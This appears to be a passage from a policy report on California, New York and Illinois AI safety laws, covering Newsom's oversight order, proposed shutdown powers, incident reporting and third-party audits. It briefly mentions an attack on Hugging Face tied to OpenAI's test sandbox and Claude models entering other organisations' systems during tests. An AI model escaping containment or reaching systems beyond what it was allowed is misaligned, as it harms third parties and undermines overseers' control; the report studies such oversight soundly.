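On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out both laws faster and to convene experts to recommend further changes within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the ideas he asked them to consider, including placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having independent evaluators verify the documents SB 53 requires, and expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

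Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November, exactly on time. Like the tasks in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, this one was specific and had a deadline and a leader publicly committed to it. It was also much easier than auditing a developer.

The experts went further than the September list, according to Random Lengths News, whose account closely follows the governor's announcement. They proposed that:

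- the state set minimum safety standards for companies to follow
- outside organisations test models during training and development as well as before release
- companies report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models
- the state be able to order an emergency shutdown
- the state be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input

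The Legislature would have to enact most of these proposals, and a new governor takes office in January 2027. The shutdown order and the limit on self-improvement would be discretionary powers, but setting standards could be a duty if the Legislature requires an agency to do it by a deadline.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight of California's representatives in Congress had called the concerns behind it hypothetical. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right, though he was defending his own bill while running for Congress. The audits might also have revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's sandbox before the attack, but only if an auditor had examined how OpenAI ran its tests.

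The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Congressman Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, still thinks the federal government should do the regulating. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, from the newsletter AI Central, argues that audits and similar requirements favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. It also points out that OpenAI had switched off safety systems before the attack, and criticises the proposals circulating in September for not addressing how companies build sandboxes or run such tests.

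Cost is a good reason to require audits only of companies above a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does with its heavier duties. The complaint about sandboxes is less persuasive now, because the November recommendations include verified containment plans and oversight during development.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. She also announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and issue annual reports. The department regulates banks and insurers, so it is used to examining companies, whereas California's reports go to an office that mainly deals with emergencies.

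Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first law in the country to require outside safety audits of AI developers, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits will be yearly, starting in 2028. They should make the state less dependent on what companies say about themselves, since an auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework.

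But faster reports and outside audits don't change what counts as an incident. Arnold and Llerena write that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. If the attack on Hugging Face falls outside California's definition, New York's 72-hour reporting limit wouldn't apply to a similar attack in 2027. California could broaden its definition, but developers would then have to report some incidents there and not in the other two states, unless those states did the same.

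The three laws also share a problem with who acts on the reports. California's emergency services office must read a developer's report, but SB 53 doesn't specify what the office should do if the report is alarming. The office could alert the attorney general or the governor, or just count the incident in its next yearly summary. Arnold and Llerena warn that information is of little use to a state agency with limited authority, and they criticise some states for restricting the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments. Federal agencies would often be better able to handle a threat to national security.

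In September, the legislators who wrote the three laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked AI companies to agree among themselves on a pace of development and let outsiders verify it, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Illinois will need auditors by 2028, and California may soon need them too. Far fewer companies will owe audits than the hundreds of English councils whose accounts went unaudited because there were too few auditors, but each audit will be harder. Lindsay said that OpenAI had identified billions of agent actions in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. For that single incident, OpenAI brought in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike as well as METR and Redwood.

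*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors (2026), concluded that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The careers of its contributors suggest how small the field is. One author now works at the emergency services office, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The office needs people who understand AI, so hiring one of the authors should help its reviews. But when overseers, auditors and developers all recruit from the same small group, many auditors will be examining former colleagues or possible future employers.

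Demand for auditors is also growing for reasons unrelated to Illinois. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and the November recommendations would require testing at every stage of a model's development. If those requirements take effect before enough people can do the work, auditors may have to rush or narrow their audits to meet the deadlines. The register under AB 1405 should at least help California count the available auditors before it makes audits compulsory.

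Outside evaluators also make mistakes. Guru testified that one of Anthropic's partners had left internet access open during the tests in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and she described the error as a miscommunication between the company and its vendor. An audit law that only requires auditors to be independent would do little to prevent this, so their competence matters too.

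### Federal law

Congress could pass a law that overrides these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order seeking a uniform national policy on AI and discouraging state regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so overriding SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month creates no legal duty.

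A federal reporting rule could coexist with California's. SB 53 lets the state's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident reports, provided the standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also violate California law.
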